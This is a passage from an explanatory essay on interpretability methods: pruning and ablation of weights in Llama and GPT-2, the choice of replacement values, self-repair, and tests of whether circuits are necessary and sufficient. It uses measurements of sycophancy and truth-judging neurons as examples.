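This is almost inevitable with so few weights. In the type of MLP that Llama uses, each hidden unit multiplies a value from the gate projection by one from the up projection, and the down projection passes on the result. A unit therefore contributes nothing unless it keeps at least one weight in each of the three matrices. The sycophancy selection takes about eight weights from each matrix, and a block has 14,336 hidden units. If the weights lay at random positions, the chance that a given block had even one working unit would be about one in 400,000. Attention would be almost as limited, so almost no information would move from the prompt to the response.

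The collapse is therefore weak evidence about what the chosen weights do. Even if those weights contained everything specific to harmful responses, the model couldn't generate a paragraph without the weights for grammar.

A more informative test would preserve the model's general abilities. For example, a researcher could zero the 10,000 unprotected weights that rank highest for sycophancy and then restore only the top 1,000. If sycophancy returned to its original level, those 1,000 would be sufficient given the rest of the model. If it stayed low, some of the other 9,000 would be needed too.

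### Choosing a replacement value

The result of a removal also depends on what replaces the missing part. Senthil Kumar gives a removed edge the value it would have had on a different prompt, because the next component may never normally receive a zero. If performance fell after zeroing, the cause could be the lost information or the unfamiliar input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual replacements on one scale. They studied neurons that help models judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the statement being judged, $a'$ its activation on the other statement in the pair, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

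$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

The dose is 1 if the activation keeps its original value and −1 if it takes the value from the other statement. At 0, the activation no longer distinguishes true from false.

Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Replacing it with 5 gives a dose of 0 for both. Replacing it with 0 gives a dose of −5 for the true statement and 5 for the false one, so either way the neuron signals "false" five times as strongly as it normally does for a false statement. A value borrowed from another prompt could give any dose. A value of 6, for example, would change nothing for the true statement and reverse the signal for the false one.

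Replacing activations with their average over the dataset is roughly neutral overall, but not for every pair. If the average is 5 and a pair has activations of 5.25 and 5.15, the dose is 4 or −4. The dose gets larger as the difference within a pair gets smaller.

Zeroing a weight can remove more than the information that interests the researcher, even though zero is an ordinary value for a weight. Suppose a weight of 0.2 has an input of 6 when the user endorses an option and 4 otherwise, so it contributes 1.2 or 0.8 to its output. Zeroing it removes the difference of 0.4, which depends on the user's endorsement, and also a constant of about 1, which doesn't. If zeroing the weight reduced sycophancy, a researcher could add the constant back to test which part was responsible. Sycophancy would return if the constant was what mattered, and stay low if it was the part that varies with the input.

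### Self-repair

Removing a component can have a surprisingly small effect because others compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. Early work on the naming task in GPT-2 found backup attention heads that took over when the main ones were removed. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect.

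*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) followed the process in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time. As the contribution of the surviving retrieval heads shrank, the backup response grew. Heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, and by the tenth removal almost none of the suppression was left.

It may seem that the backup components switch on when they detect a loss. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they were responding all along. They measured how much each downstream component contributed to the verdict at different doses, and found that the contribution nearly followed a straight line:

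$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the dose is zero. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the upstream signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Suppose the signal adds $5\lambda$ to the lead of the correct answer and a counterweight adds $-2\lambda$. The lead is 3 in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, and 0 at a dose of 0. Removing the signal lowers the lead by only 3, although the signal contributed 5, because the counterweight's contribution of $-2$ also falls to zero.

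Across four models, 68 of 81 downstream components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one true-or-false task with a one-word answer, and they selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth. Self-repair may work differently when a model writes a long response.

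The Pythia results only partly fit this account. The suppression seems to fade because it has less to offset. But when the experimenters cut only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the selected backup heads, the backup response did not appear, so it must depend on a less direct route.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers also compensate in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averages about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern, so correction between neighbouring layers can't explain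 all self-repair.

The gradient in the first-order score already includes the steady response of a counterweight, so the signal in the example above would get a score based on its net effect of 3. The gradient would not include the response of a backup that switched on only after the removal, so the score would overestimate the effect of pruning. With either kind of self-repair, the measured effect understates the contribution that the pruned weights made in the intact model.

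### Testing what is kept

Circuit discovery addresses sufficiency by looking for a small part of the model that can still do a task. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) learns a mask over edges, much as Matryoshka attribution learns one over components. It replaces the normal signal on each masked edge with an average value or the value from a corrupted prompt. The aim is to remove as many edges as possible while preserving the model's output.

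This avoids the collapse described above because the removed edges still carry plausible values, but it also weakens the claim of sufficiency. In the naming task, a corrupted prompt still supplies the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit is sufficient only when it has that information. Circuits found in this way typically fail when zeros replace everything outside them.

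Chen and colleagues used the stricter test, in which all other edges are set to zero, and added a penalty to the search for reusing edges from a circuit already found. This produced two circuits for the naming task in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Each circuit by itself gave the right answer every time. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance. By these tests, both circuits are necessary and sufficient, yet they share only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

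The small overlap doesn't rule out a shared core. Removing the first circuit leaves more than nine tenths of the second in place, but the model fails anyway. Either the 96 shared edges are very important, or the edges outside both circuits interfere. Some evidence supports a core, since 11 edges common to many circuits achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three edges achieved 86.7%. However, the full model can lose any one of those three and still perform the task, and Chen and colleagues reply that no single edge is indispensable. They also found good circuits that avoided all three edges when they treated the task's two word orders separately, though not when they combined the two orders.

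More circuits qualify when they have to preserve less of the output. The two least similar circuits from different Edge Pruning runs had a Jaccard index of 0.34 when they had to reproduce the probability of every next token, but only 0.06 when they just had to favour the right name. An option letter in a sycophancy test is a similarly narrow target, so many different circuits could probably reproduce it.

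A set of components may be sufficient to reproduce a model's output and still have nothing to do with how the model works. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) imagine splitting a model so that each input has its own component, built to reproduce the model's output on that input alone. Every component would pass a sufficiency test, but together they would amount to a lookup table.

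A stricter rule excludes such cases by requiring every set of components that contains the important ones to reproduce the output. The lookup table fails because a component built for one input would disrupt the output on others. The rule also identifies important components that cancel out. If two components add 3 and −3 to an output, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant parts at once could miss them. Removing only one changes the output by 3, so the stricter rule counts both as important.

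Bushnaq and colleagues applied this rule to a language model with 67 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. They split its matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token position. There are too many combinations of the remaining parts to test them all, so the method samples some at random and also searches for harmful ones. This adversarial search uses gradient ascent to choose how much to reduce each supposedly unimportant part to change the output as much as possible.

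Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the original and altered models, which is zero if the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of parts that the method labels unimportant can therefore severely damage the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since a long enough search can exploit faint noise from parts that play no real role on an input. But they think a much more robust decomposition is possible, and they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

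### Which claims need both

Evidence of necessity is enough to support claims about dependence, such as the finding that Llama's sycophancy and its response to reliable sources both depend partly on the same 1,000 weights. Claims about separability don't require evidence of sufficiency either, because they concern only the effects of pruning. Orgad and colleagues also report that pruning weights selected on requests for malware makes a model worse at producing hate speech, and this too is a claim only about the effects of pruning.

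A claim that certain weights carry out a behaviour needs evidence of both necessity and sufficiency. Removing weights can break a behaviour just because they support the model's processing in general, and weights that reproduce the behaviour on their own might do so only by storing an output for each input. To call the weights *the* mechanism, a researcher would also have to search for alternatives and find none.

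It is even harder to show that two behaviours have separate mechanisms. Their necessary sets can be disjoint even when both behaviours depend on the same unpruned weights, so a researcher would need to find a sufficient set for each behaviour and compare those. Even then, a small overlap might be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since GPT-2's two nearly disjoint circuits perform the same task.
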